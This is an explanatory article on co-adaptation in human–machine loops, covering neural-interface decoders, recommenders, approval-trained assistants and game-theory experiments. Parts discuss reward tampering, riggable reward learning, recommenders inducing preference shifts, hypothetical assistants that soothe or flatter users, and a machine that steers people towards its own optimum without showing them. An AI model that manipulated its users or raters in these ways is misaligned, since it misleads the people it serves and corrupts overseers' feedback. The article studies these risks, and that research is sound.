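# Who adapts to whom when people and learning machines share a closed loop

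## Two learners in one loop: what can change, and on which side

Co-adaptation occurs when a person learns to use a device while the device's software learns from that person, each responding to the other. It can happen with brain–computer interfaces, recommender systems and AI assistants.

A cursor task from the University of Washington is a small, fairly complete example of two learners in one loop. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) placed 64 electrodes on each volunteer's forearm and asked the volunteer to make a cursor follow a moving target on a screen by tensing muscles. A program turned the muscle signals into cursor movement. It began each five-minute trial with random settings and recalculated them about every twenty seconds from what the person had just done. If the cursor is following the target well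 by the fourth minute, the person may have learned which muscles push it where, or the program may have found settings that suit whatever the person was doing anyway. Both may also have happened, in which case each was adjusting to the other as it changed.

The person and the program form a closed loop, in which each side's output is the other's input. The program takes in the person's muscle signals and moves a cursor, which the person watches. In an open loop, engineers would record the muscle signals first and fit the program afterwards, so the person would not see the result while producing the signals.

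The decoder is the algorithm that turns brain or muscle signals into commands for a device. The encoder is the user's own mapping from what they intend to the signals they produce; Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe it as the user's control scheme. In the simplest model that Madduri uses, both are multiplications. A person aiming at position τ produces a signal u = Eτ, and the decoder turns it into a cursor position y = Du. So y = DEτ, and the cursor lands on the target when DE = 1. If E is 0.5 and D is 1, the cursor gets only halfway there. Doubling either D or E corrects this, and the screen looks the same either way. The engineers can look D up in a log, but they have to estimate E from the person's behaviour. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor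 control*, note more generally that engineers directly control and fully know only one of the two learners.

Three more terms apply to both sides. An objective is what a learner is trying to achieve, written as a cost to make small or a reward to make large. The cursor decoder's cost adds the error in the cursor's velocity to a penalty on large decoder settings. Madduri's model gives the person a similar cost, tracking error plus effort, but this is a hypothesis, while the decoder's cost is written in its code. The learning rate is how far a learner moves at each update. The decoder's program calculates the settings that would have done best over the last twenty seconds, then moves only part of the way towards them. A policy is a rule for how one side responds to whatever the other side does. The decoder's update procedure is a policy, since any twenty seconds of signals determine the next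 settings. People also have policies, such as pushing harder whenever the cursor lags, but nobody has written them down.

The word "adaptive" does not specify who adapts to whom. ExSitu's *Human-computer partnerships*, a research group's account of its own programme, lists four relations: people adapt to computers, people adapt computers to unplanned uses, computers adapt to people, and computers adapt people. One system can involve several of them. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Burden, a co-leader of the cursor work, says the team makes "devices that adapt to you". Burden also suggests that a rehabilitation interface could draw out muscle activity that would be hard to get by instruction. Such an interface would be changing its user, for the user's benefit.

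### The levels at which each side can change

An overseer (a person whose judgements are used to train, correct or approve a system) needs to know which side changed, and also whether its goals changed or only its behaviour. A person can start clicking on different things without wanting different things, and a program can behave differently while pursuing the same goal.

| Level | Example | What would show a change |
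|---|---|---|
| Person: momentary behaviour | Tenses another muscle; clicks on another video | A record of actions |
| Person: learned skill | Steers well again the next day | A test after a break, or on a new task |
| Person: stated preference or judgement | Rates an answer as good | The same question, in the same words, at two times |
| Person: endorsed goals | Wants to be someone who eats healthily | What the person stands by after reflection, knowing what influenced them |
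| Machine: outputs | The cursor speeds up; the feed fills with cookery | A log of outputs |
| Machine: parameters | The decoder's stored numbers | A comparison of saved copies |
| Machine: the objective | What counts as an error, or as a good answer | The code, or the learned model that does the scoring |

Motor learning researchers have long distinguished performance from skill. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* explains that a test at the end of practice measures performance, which may be temporary. A retention test comes hours or days later, so that passing effects can wear off, and a transfer test asks for the skill in a new situation. These tests matter partly because of the guidance hypothesis, which *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning* summarises: learners may rely on extra feedback during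 practice without developing the same control on their own. An adaptive decoder may also be compensating for the person, so good tracking during practice is weak evidence of skill. A better test would bring the person back after a break and keep the decoder fixed.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is riskier, and much everyday software does it. Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people's choices show what they want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a partial model, since people have limited time and knowledge. They also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot determine both how rational a person is and what the person prefers, unless the observer adds assumptions about what people ought to want. A choice might be a well-executed plan or a mistake. It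 also depends on what was on offer, so someone whose feed shows little but cookery will watch a lot of cookery.

In the framework that Franklin and colleagues propose, behaviour and preference each cause the other, and capability feeds into preference because people tend to like what they find easy. A month of watching cookery may well produce a taste for it, but that taste is a second change with its own cause, and it needs its own evidence. They define preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking, including habits and passing emotions. That definition is too broad for judging whether a machine has altered what a person wants.

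Stated preferences can also be unreliable, because people may answer dishonestly or respond to the wording of the question. Even an honest answer can conflict with what the person endorses. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them, and call such wishes meta-preferences. They also include preferences about how one's preferences form. A person might be content to acquire a taste through practice but object to acquiring it through subliminal influence.

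A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, rather than better information about what they already wanted. A reader who drops a news source on learning that it invents quotations may have wanted accurate news all along. Some formal work does not separate the two cases. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's evaluations depend on a single "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. This suits their purpose of asking what a machine gains by changing that state, but a change of state in their model is not necessarily a preference shift.

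The levels are easier to inspect on the machine's side, but people still confuse them. A decoder with frozen settings produces new outputs as soon as the muscle signals change. The cursor decoder's parameters change about every twenty seconds, while the formula for its objective stays the same. For objectives in reinforcement learning (training by reward), *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the implemented reward function, which actually runs, and the observed reward, which is the number the system receives. The observed reward can rise because the machine does the task better, or because it has altered the reward function or the information going into it. In the second case, the rise is not evidence that the machine does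 the task better.

When a recommender and its users are both learning, an improvement in the recommender's predictions can have more than one cause. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists three possible explanations for continued improvement, only the first of which leaves the users unchanged: the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

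### Who writes the machine's objective

A brain–computer interface uses a decoder to turn neural activity into movement of a cursor, a robotic arm or a wheelchair. *An adaptive closed-loop ECoG decoder for long-term and stable bimanual control* (2022) describes one that lets a person with tetraplegia drive an exoskeleton through implants; the software reads the brain signals ten times a second and updates the decoder every fifteen seconds. Engineers write the objective, usually some version of "make the device do what the user intends", and it stays fixed during use. The machine learns the decoder's parameters from the person. Nobody can observe intention directly. In the cursor task, the experimenter puts the target on the screen and so knows where the user is meant to go. Elsewhere engineers need a substitute, and *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control* names three: inferring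 the intention from the goals of the task, letting the decoder train itself by statistical inference, and extracting error signals from the brain. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* includes a decoder of the last kind, whose updates depend on error-related brain responses. The person then supplies part of the training signal, but the engineers still decide that the decoder should reduce errors.

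In closed-loop brain stimulation, the influence runs the other way, from the machine to the brain. An implant records brain activity and adjusts its electrical pulses in response. In Parkinson's disease, the device often tracks beta activity, a rhythm of very roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when movement is slow and stiff, and it raises the current when the rhythm grows too strong. The rhythm is a proxy signal, a measurable quantity the machine acts on in place of what the person cares about, here the ability to move. Engineers write the control rule, and a clinician chooses each patient's set point, the target value or range for the signal. The patient's own view of how things are going therefore affects the objective only when the clinician acts on it. Stimulation can also change a person without any decision on their part. When it treats depression or a compulsion,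 it is meant to change the person's mood or what they feel driven to do.

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each user sees. As Franklin and colleagues observe, the platform company writes the objective with its own interests in mind, such as clicks, purchases and time on the site. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), systems that plan over many steps generally use the engagement at each step as the reward for that step. This formula is fixed, but engagement depends on the user's state at that moment, which earlier recommendations helped to produce. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that choosing a recommender also means implicitly choosing which internal states to induce in its users. A recommender can therefore score higher because its users have become easier to please,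 even if its objective hasn't changed.

Assistants trained on human approval are chatbots and similar systems whose developers ask people to rate or compare answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the assistant towards answers that it scores highly. The company chooses the raters and writes their instructions, so it has plenty of influence over the result. But no engineer writes down what a good answer is. The reward model takes that from people's judgements. (Developers train on other signals as well, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, and a rater's opinion has no bearing on those.)

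### When the objective comes from the person's judgements

The decoder's cost function doesn't change if a volunteer in the cursor task loses interest in the target. But if raters come to prefer flattering answers, the next reward model will score flattery higher, and the developers will train the assistant to flatter. Human judgement sets the standard for the assistant's behaviour, and that behaviour can in turn affect the judgement. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) write in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that when a system learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, the human's feedback becomes a target of optimisation.

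Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines which career the child will value. Reward is easier to collect in banking, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". If the parents agree with each other and the child does not know what they think, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable. If the child instead knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", a reward-seeking child asks the mother and scores 10. This process is riggable, because the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask and learns nothing from the answer.

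In this story, picking the more convenient parent as judge was enough, and neither parent changed their mind. A machine whose outputs can also change what the judge thinks has a second way to get the same result.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that preventing a system from shifting its objective on average is not enough. In one example, a chess program flips a coin to decide which side it plays. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the swap does not shift the objective on average. But after the swap, the program is rewarded for losing, which is far easier than winning.

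None of this proves that a particular assistant manipulates anyone. Everitt and colleagues note that a causal diagram with no path from a system's actions to its reward function rules out an incentive to tamper by that route, but that a path shows only that the incentive could exist. The worry also applies to a machine that has no plan, because training towards approval favours whatever raises approval, whether that is a better answer or a more easily satisfied rater.

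Collecting the judgements once and then leaving them alone can be risky, but so can relying on the person's later judgements. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a hypothetical example of each. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than continual encouragement did. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose developers learned a reward model from his preferences on the first day and kept training the chatbot against it. If Charlie approved of some unhealthy habits of thought that day, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would later have come to question their value.

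## Working out where a human–machine loop will settle

When two learners keep responding to each other, the loop often settles somewhere neither would have chosen. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can predict where if someone can write down each side's objective. In the cursor task, the person's objective was only a guess. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, avoided guessing by giving people an objective. They asked each volunteer to keep a bar on a screen as small as possible by moving a mouse or finger sideways. The bar's height depended on the position of the mouse or finger and on a hidden number chosen by a program. The journal version appeared under the same title in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025 (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025).

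### Two costs and two places to settle

Write h for the person's position, from −1 at the left edge of the window to +1 at the right, and m for the machine's number. The bar showed the person's cost (actually its square root, to make small differences easier to see):

c_H(h, m) = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The program had its own cost to minimise:

c_M(h, m) = ½m² + h² − hm

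The machine's cost can also be written as ½(m − h)² + ½h², which is zero only when h and m are both 0. The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7. The two objectives conflict only partly, because at some values of h and m one side can lower its cost without raising the other's.

A best response is the action that best serves one side's objective, given what the other side does. With m held fixed, c_H is lowest when h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, so the person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. The same calculation for the machine gives m = h, so its best response is to copy the person.

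At a Nash equilibrium, neither side gains by changing only its own action, so both equations hold at once. Substituting m = h into the person's equation gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so h = −0.2. The Nash point is (−0.2, −0.2), where the person's cost is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.02.

The person can do much better by taking the copying into account. If m always equals h, the person's cost becomes

c_H(h, h) = (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

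which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when one side, the leader, chooses knowing how the other, the follower, will respond. Here the person leads. At (0.2, 0.2) the person's cost is 0.080, a little over half of what it was at the Nash point, and the machine's is still 0.02.

A person who always tries to shrink the bar can still end up with a cost of 0.144. Suppose both sides start at zero, where the person's cost is 0.096, and the machine reacts slowly. While m is still 0, the person lowers the cost to 0.087 by moving left to −0.133. Then the machine catches up, and the cost rises to 0.124. The person moves a little further left, which helps briefly, and the machine follows again. Each of the person's moves lowers the cost at the time, but together they lead to the Nash point.

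### A faster machine lets the person lead

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In one experiment, they varied only the machine's learning rate, α. The machine updated its number sixty times a second, moving it a fraction α of the way towards the person's position. At α = 0.003 it took about four seconds to close half the gap, and at α = 1 it copied the person at once. At α = 0 it stayed at −0.2, the value the experimenters had set. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates, in random order. The program swapped left and right in half the trials so that people could not memorise a good position.

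With the slowest machine (α = 0), people's typical positions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash position of −0.2. This is not very surprising, because the machine was already at its Nash value and the person only had to find the best reply. With the fastest machine, their typical positions were statistically indistinguishable from the leader's position of 0.2. This result is more informative, because people found that position without seeing m or knowing the machine's rule.

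People must have been detecting the combined effect of their own move and the machine's reply. If they had used the simplest kind of trial and error, with each side moving in whatever direction lowered its own cost while the other side held still, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where the pair could come to rest. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who tries a small change, gives the machine time to react, and then compares costs, and this reproduced the shift from the Nash point to the human-led point.

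So a machine that adapts very readily can let the person determine the outcome. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) gives a similar result for games with a fixed list of actions. A learner has "no swap regret" if, in the long run, it could not have done noticeably better by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. Against such a learner, an opponent can do no better in the long run than to play the leader's Stackelberg strategy in every round. The argument applies whichever side is human, so a person who adapts reliably to a machine can also end up as the follower.

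*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern when the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one, with 30 people in each version. These groups saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 people instead saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed the cost at each nearby position. The extra information moved people's choices back towards the Nash point, and their cost went up when the machine adapted at a medium speed.

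The likely reason is that the program calculated the shading for the machine's current number. The map was correct for a machine whose number stayed fixed, and it guided people towards the best position against such a machine. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map most when they could not anticipate what the machine would do. An accurate display of immediate results could mislead an overseer in the same way if it leaves out how the system will respond to a correction.

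None of this settles how quickly a decoder in a neural interface should update, since its user also has a skill to learn.

### A machine that models the person

In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine chose policies of the form m = Lh + ℓ instead of single numbers. The slope L sets how strongly the machine's movement m responds to the person's movement h. The machine started by copying the person, with L = 1. It ran two trials that differed only in the constant ℓ and compared the person's typical positions to estimate how far the person moves for each unit the machine moves. It then adopted the policy that would be best if the person kept reacting in that way, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

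The theory shows how a machine can raise its own cost by adjusting to the person's reaction. Against a machine that copies them, the person's reaction has a slope of −0.2, so they move left by 0.2 when the machine moves right by 1. The machine calculates that it should respond more strongly, with a slope m of 1.17, since a higher m should push the person back towards zero. But a more responsive machine gives the person more to gain by moving right, because each step now produces a larger response that benefits them more. The person's best position moves from 0.20 to 0.24, and the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to about 0.031.

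Continuing in this way leads to a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side's assumption about how the other reacts is correct. In this game it lies at about (0.276, 0.373). The person's cost there is about 0.060 and the machine's is about 0.043, so modelling the person has more than doubled the machine's cost. Twenty people played this version. By the final round, the slopes on both sides were statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones. People's positions had moved beyond 0.2 but had not quite reached 0.276.

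The machine wrongly modelled the person's reactions as fixed, when they were partly a response to its own policy. An accurate model of how someone behaves now can therefore become inaccurate once the machine acts on it.

### How a machine can steer someone who is responding optimally

The machine could also lead by choosing one value of m and holding it fixed. Since the person will reply with h = m/3 − 2/15, the machine's best choice is m = −0.08, to which the person replies with h = −0.16. This lowers the machine's cost only from 0.020 to 0.016.

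Committing to a policy gives it much more control. In a reverse Stackelberg outcome, the leader chooses a policy under which the follower's own best response lands where the leader's objective is best served. The machine's optimum is (0, 0), so consider policies of the form m = Lh, each of which is a straight line through that point. Along such a line the person's cost is

c_H(h, Lh) = ½(1 − (2/3)L + (7/15)L²)h² + (2/15 − (22/75)L)h + 12/125

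Close to h = 0, the middle term decides which way the person goes. A move to the right costs the person 2/15 per unit directly. It also raises m, which the person likes, and this saves (22/75)L per unit. If L = 0 there is no saving, and the person goes left to −0.133. If L = 1 the saving is larger than the direct cost, and the person goes right to 0.2. The two cancel exactly when

L = (2/15) ÷ (22/75) = 5/11

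Under the policy m = (5/11)h, the person's cost is roughly 0.397h² + 0.096. This is lowest at h = 0, where m is also 0. The machine's cost is at its minimum there too. Moving to 0.2, the position that worked so well against the copying machine, would raise the person's cost to 0.112.

In their experiment on this kind of steering, Chasnov and colleagues did not give the machine the person's cost function, so it could not calculate 5/11. It started with a slope of L = 1 and again ran trials in pairs, with slightly different slopes in the two trials. It then compared its own cost in each and moved the slope in the direction that lowered it. In theory, the first adjustment takes L from 1 to about 0.88, and repeated adjustments bring it to 5/11.

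People's positions moved from around 0.2 almost to zero over ten rounds. The machine's final cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, but its slope was still significantly above 5/11, so it had not quite finished learning. The statistics in the 2023 version may rest on fewer people than the 20 it reports. Dividing a t statistic by the effect size should give about the square root of the number of observations, and here the result is 3, which suggests nine or ten observations. The repeats are reassuring, though, because the machine also steered people to its optimum when it started from a slope of zero, when the experimenters moved its target around a grid of nine points, and when they used cost functions of a different shape.

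| Where the loop settles | (h, m) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash point | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads, machine copies | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions | (0.276, 0.373) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum, through m = (5/11)h | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | (0.1, 0.7) | 0 | 0.185 |

Steering raised the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.096, which is still well below the 0.144 of the Nash point. The steering machine therefore left people better off than a very slow one would have. But a fair judgement depends on which alternatives were available, and here a machine that simply copied was available and would have served people better.

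Burden's slides about the experiments, *human/machine interaction is a sensorimotor game*, present this one under the heading "machine manipulation" and report that the machine can "coerce" the person into any equilibrium it is set to reach. "Coerce" is a strong word, since people remained free to put the cursor anywhere, but the machine had arranged the consequences so that they would choose its target position, and it never showed them the arrangement.

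The method works only under three conditions. At the machine's chosen point, the person's cost has to depend on what the machine does, because otherwise nothing can offset the person's own preference for moving. The slope has to make that point the lowest-cost point on the line. And the person has to keep responding to the policy as given. Chasnov and colleagues note that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its policy themselves, although the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on without end. They saw no such contest in their data, but the instructions discouraged one. People were told to keep the bar small throughout, so accepting a taller bar for a while to influence the machine would have meant disobeying.

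The volunteers generally rated their own performance highly, with a median of −6 on a scale from −10 ("perfect") to 10 ("failure"). That figure pools 120 people from several versions of all three experiments, so it can't show whether people in the steering experiment felt any different. They may not have, because the bar really was as small as they could make it.

The people's objective was the same formula from the first trial to the last, but the machine changed the value that formula gave for each cursor position, so they settled at 0 instead of 0.2. An observer who recorded only the cursor might wrongly conclude that their preferences had changed.

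### Using the same method to find the person's optimum

The ability to steer people without knowing their objective can also work in their favour. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the machine no cost of its own. It had to find the pair of actions that minimised the person's cost, and it could observe only what the person did. The algorithm searches only for this minimum, whereas the usual approach is to infer the person's whole cost function from their behaviour.

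The cost in this game was

c(h, m) = ½h² + ½m²

with its minimum at (0, 0). The machine keeps an estimate of where the minimum is, which I will write as (a, b) — a for the person's action and b for its own.

Each round has two trials. In one, the machine holds its number m at b, records the value at which the person's number h settles, and uses that value as the new a. In the other, the machine follows the policy m = (h − a) + b, so the person changes m whenever they change h. The value at which m settles becomes the new b.

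Suppose the first estimate is a = −0.2 and b = 0.6, at which the cost is 0.20.

- **Round one.** With m held at 0.6, the person's cost is ½h² + 0.18, so they choose h = 0, and the new a is 0. In the other trial the policy is m = h + 0.8. The person minimises ½h² + ½(h + 0.8)², which gives h = −0.4 and therefore m = 0.4. The estimate is now (0, 0.4), with a cost of 0.08.
- **Round two.** With m held at 0.4, the person again chooses h = 0. The other policy is now m = h + 0.4, and the person's best choice is h = −0.2, which gives m = 0.2. The estimate is now (0, 0.2), with a cost of 0.02.

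From here the error halves in every round. After ten rounds, the number that the experiments used, it would be below 0.001.

The method works because it tests each estimate with two slopes. In the steering experiment, the person stayed at the machine's optimum because a slope of 5/11 made two opposing effects cancel. With any other slope through that point, the person would have moved away. At the person's own optimum, no small change in h or m would help them, so they stay there whatever the slope. For bowl-shaped costs like these, a point where the person stays under two different slopes must be their optimum.

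The same update would also help the person in the game with the bar. Suppose the estimate starts at (0, 0), where the steering machine left people. With m held at 0, the person moves to −0.133, and when the machine copies them, both sides settle at 0.2. The new estimate is therefore (−0.133, 0.2). Two more rounds take it to about (0.03, 0.65), close to the person's optimum of (0.1, 0.7), and bring their cost down from 0.096 to about 0.002. Isa and colleagues say the algorithm also converged with this cost function in pilot experiments, but they do not report the data.

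In the main experiments, 80 people played the one-dimensional game, ten from each of eight starting estimates. Another 20 people played each of three versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The machine's estimate approached the person's optimum in all four games, and the one-dimensional results closely matched the simulations. However, the number of trials grows quickly as each side controls more numbers. Each round took two trials in the simplest game and five when both sides controlled two numbers, because the machine has to vary every combination of its actions and the person's separately. With ten numbers on each side, a round would take 101 trials.

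In their follow-up, *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) prove that a learning algorithm of this kind converges to optimal policies even though the helper never sees the cost function or its values. A poster on the work (Isa, 2026) describes experiments with 80 people, ten from each starting point.

### When nobody has prescribed the person's cost

In all the experiments with bars and circles, the experimenters chose the person's cost function and displayed its value continuously. Isa and colleagues call this a key limitation of their study, though it was a sensible way to begin because it made it possible to check whether the machine had found the right answer. Because the objective was assigned and stayed fixed, these studies show machines changing people's behaviour, but they cannot show whether a person who spends months with a machine that steers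 them comes to want something else.

Outside the laboratory, a designer has to obtain the person's cost function in some other way or do without it. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a controller that estimates the cost function from behaviour while the person works. Ten people did a tracking task, switching between active and passive phases according to instructions on a monitor. The estimated weight they put on position rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds in the active phase and fell rapidly in the passive phase. The estimate is useful if the controller needs to know how hard someone is trying, but it is weak evidence of what they want, because an on-screen instruction was enough to change it.

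Isa's algorithm avoids estimating the cost, but it still assumes that people respond optimally and that their objective stays fixed while the machine experiments on them. If someone settles at a position out of habit or fatigue, the machine will treat that position as their preference.

Walking offers a better test, since people tend to walk in ways that save energy, and researchers can measure that energy from breathing. In *Adaptive exoskeleton assistance on a self-paced treadmill using game theory algorithms*, Jin, Isa and colleagues (2026) treated walking speed as the person's action and the push from a powered hip exoskeleton as the machine's. Both participants chose to walk faster as the assistance increased, and both used less energy per metre than with the exoskeleton's power off. The game-theoretic controller did not run for enough rounds to converge, so it is still unknown whether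 it can find a walker's own optimum.

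## Setting how fast the machine learns: evidence from neural interfaces

In the bar experiment, people did better against a machine that responded quickly, but in the muscle-controlled cursor task, the faster of two decoders made people's tracking worse. The machine in the bar experiment always followed the same rule, copying the person, and its speed only made the effects of that rule easier to notice. A decoder that updates itself keeps changing which muscles move the cursor in which direction, so people may be learning a mapping that is about to change.

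Engineers still have good reasons to update a decoder during use. A decoder fitted to earlier recordings may work poorly once the person can see the cursor and react to it. The signals also drift. Madduri and colleagues cite work on implants where recordings changed within minutes and continual updating kept performance steady.

### How a decoder updates during use

Madduri's decoder uses a version of SmoothBatch, a repeating four-step procedure that Orsborn and colleagues introduced in 2012 for monkeys with brain implants.

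1. The program stores a batch of recent signals, along with the positions of the cursor and the target. In the monkey version, as *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control* describes it, a batch lasts 60 to 90 seconds. Madduri's batches lasted about 20.
2. The program infers what the user intended. In the monkey version, it takes each velocity that the decoder produced, turns it to point straight at the target and leaves the speed unchanged. If the cursor is already on the target, it sets the intended velocity to zero. In Madduri's version, the intended velocity also points at the target, but it grows with the distance left to cover.
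3. The program finds the decoder settings that would have come closest to producing those intended velocities from the recorded signals. Madduri's version also penalises large settings.
4. The program blends this best fit with the old settings.

If f is the weight on the best fit, the last step is

new settings = (1 − f) × old settings + f × best fit

Madduri's slow decoder used f = 0.25 and the fast one used f = 0.75. After three updates, the original settings still made up 42% of the slow decoder but less than 2% of the fast one.

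The second step assumes that the person was aiming at the target, even if they were resting or trying out an odd movement. If this spoils one whole batch, the slow decoder is affected less at first, but for longer. The bad fit immediately supplies 25% of the slow decoder's settings and still supplies about 11% three updates later. For the fast decoder, the share starts at 75% and falls to about 1% over the same three updates.

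### Equally good control with opposite histories

In Madduri's one-dimensional model of the cursor task, with E for the person's encoder, D for the decoder and the target at 1, the two costs are

person's cost = (1 − DE)² + λ_E E²

decoder's cost = (1 − DE)² + λ_D D²

The two λs set how heavily effort counts. Each side repeatedly takes a step in the direction that lowers its own cost, at a learning rate of a_E or a_D. Madduri acknowledges that it is debatable whether people can sense that direction, but the model is useful for seeing what the learning rates do.

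Start with no penalties. Every pair with DE = 1 then puts the cursor exactly on the target. At each step, E changes by 2a_E(1 − DE)D and D changes by 2a_D(1 − DE)E. Both changes contain the same error, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

dE/dD = (a_E D)/(a_D E)

Rearranging gives (E/a_E)dE = (D/a_D)dD, and integrating both sides gives

E²/a_E − D²/a_D = constant

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) derives a constant of the same form for a small neural network in which two layers of weights multiply each other. The constant is exact only when the network updates in very small steps, and it drifts a little when the steps are larger.

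Suppose E and D both start at 0.5, so the cursor gets only a quarter of the way to the target. The person's learning rate is 0.01 and the decoder's is 0.1. The constant is 0.25/0.01 − 0.25/0.1 = 22.5. At the end D = 1/E, so

100E² − 10/E² = 22.5

which gives E = 0.67 and D = 1.49. The decoder's setting has almost tripled, while the person's has risen by about a third. If the rates are the other way round, so are the results: E ends at 1.49 and D at 0.67. The cursor lands exactly on the target in both cases. In the first, the machine mostly adapted to the person, and in the second the person mostly adapted to the machine.

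| Person's rate | Decoder's rate | Start (E, D) | End (E, D) | DE at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 1.49) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.49, 0.67) | 1 |
| equal | equal | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.67, 1.49) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1.49, −0.67) | 1 |

In the last two rows the decoder starts with the wrong sign, so the cursor moves away from the target. Either the person or the decoder has to reverse, and in these rows the faster learner does. If the person learns faster, they would end up using their muscles in the opposite way to how they began, because the decoder was too slow to correct its sign.

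### What an effort penalty changes

With a penalty on both sides, the loop no longer has a whole line of equally good resting points. Setting both slopes to zero gives

1 − DE = √(λ_E λ_D) and E/D = √(λ_D/λ_E)

as long as the penalties are small enough for the loop not to give up and settle at zero. The ratio of the penalties now determines how the two sides share the work, and the learning rates drop out.

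If both penalties are 0.01, E and D both settle at about 0.995 and the cursor falls 1% short of the target. If the engineers then raise only the decoder's penalty, to 0.04, the decoder shrinks to 0.7, the person's encoder grows to 1.4, and the cursor falls 2% short. The difference is hardly noticeable on the screen, but the person's cost doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, and nearly all of it is effort.

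Learning rates still matter until the loop settles, which can take a long time. With equal rates and penalties of 0.01, the loop approaches the line of nearly perfect pairs about a hundred times faster than it then drifts along that line to its resting point. A short session would therefore mostly show the division of labour that the learning rates produced.

### How fast is too fast

Near a perfect pair, and again without penalties, each step multiplies the remaining error by

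1 − 2(a_E D² + a_D E²)

The error shrinks only if a_E D² + a_D E² is below 1. When E = D = 1, the two learning rates, a_E and a_D, must add up to less than 1, so how fast a decoder can safely learn depends on how fast its user learns.

Suppose both learning rates are 0.6 and the cursor is 0.1 short of the target. Either learner alone would correct by about 0.12, overshoot slightly, and then settle. Together they correct by about 0.24, because neither allows for the other's correction. This leaves the cursor about 0.14 past the target, so the next correction is larger still.

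Madduri calls the resting points without penalties unstable. More exactly, when the rates are low enough, the loop is stable in the direction that affects the cursor and neutral along the line DE = 1. If the person and the decoder drift along that line, nothing pulls them back, so both could keep changing while the cursor's performance stayed perfect.

Madduri's main worked case sets both penalties to 0.5, where the condition looks much more relaxed because each rate only has to be below 1, whatever the other one is. When D rises slightly, each unit of E moves the cursor further, which gives the person more reason to raise E, but less error is left to correct, which gives them less reason. These two effects cancel only when DE = 0.5. With equal penalties of λ, the loop settles at DE = 1 − λ, so the learners decouple only when the penalty is 0.5. At that penalty, the cursor also stops halfway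 to the target, which nobody would want from a real interface. With both penalties at 0.1 and the two rates equal, each rate has to be below about 0.56.

The rates in these formulas are easy to relate to SmoothBatch's f, though they are not the same quantity. Without penalties, a refitted and blended decoder corrects a share f of the remaining error at each update. If the person corrects a share g of the same error at the same time, a share of roughly 1 − f − g remains. The cursor overshoots once f + g exceeds 1, and the error grows once f + g exceeds 2. With Madduri's fast decoder, a person who corrected more than a quarter of the error between updates would cause some overshoot, but the error would not grow. The overshoot would disappear if the person and the decoder took strict turns, because each would respond only to the error the other had left. The turns are never strict, however,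 because a decoder fitted to the last twenty seconds is partly fitted to what the person was doing twenty seconds ago.

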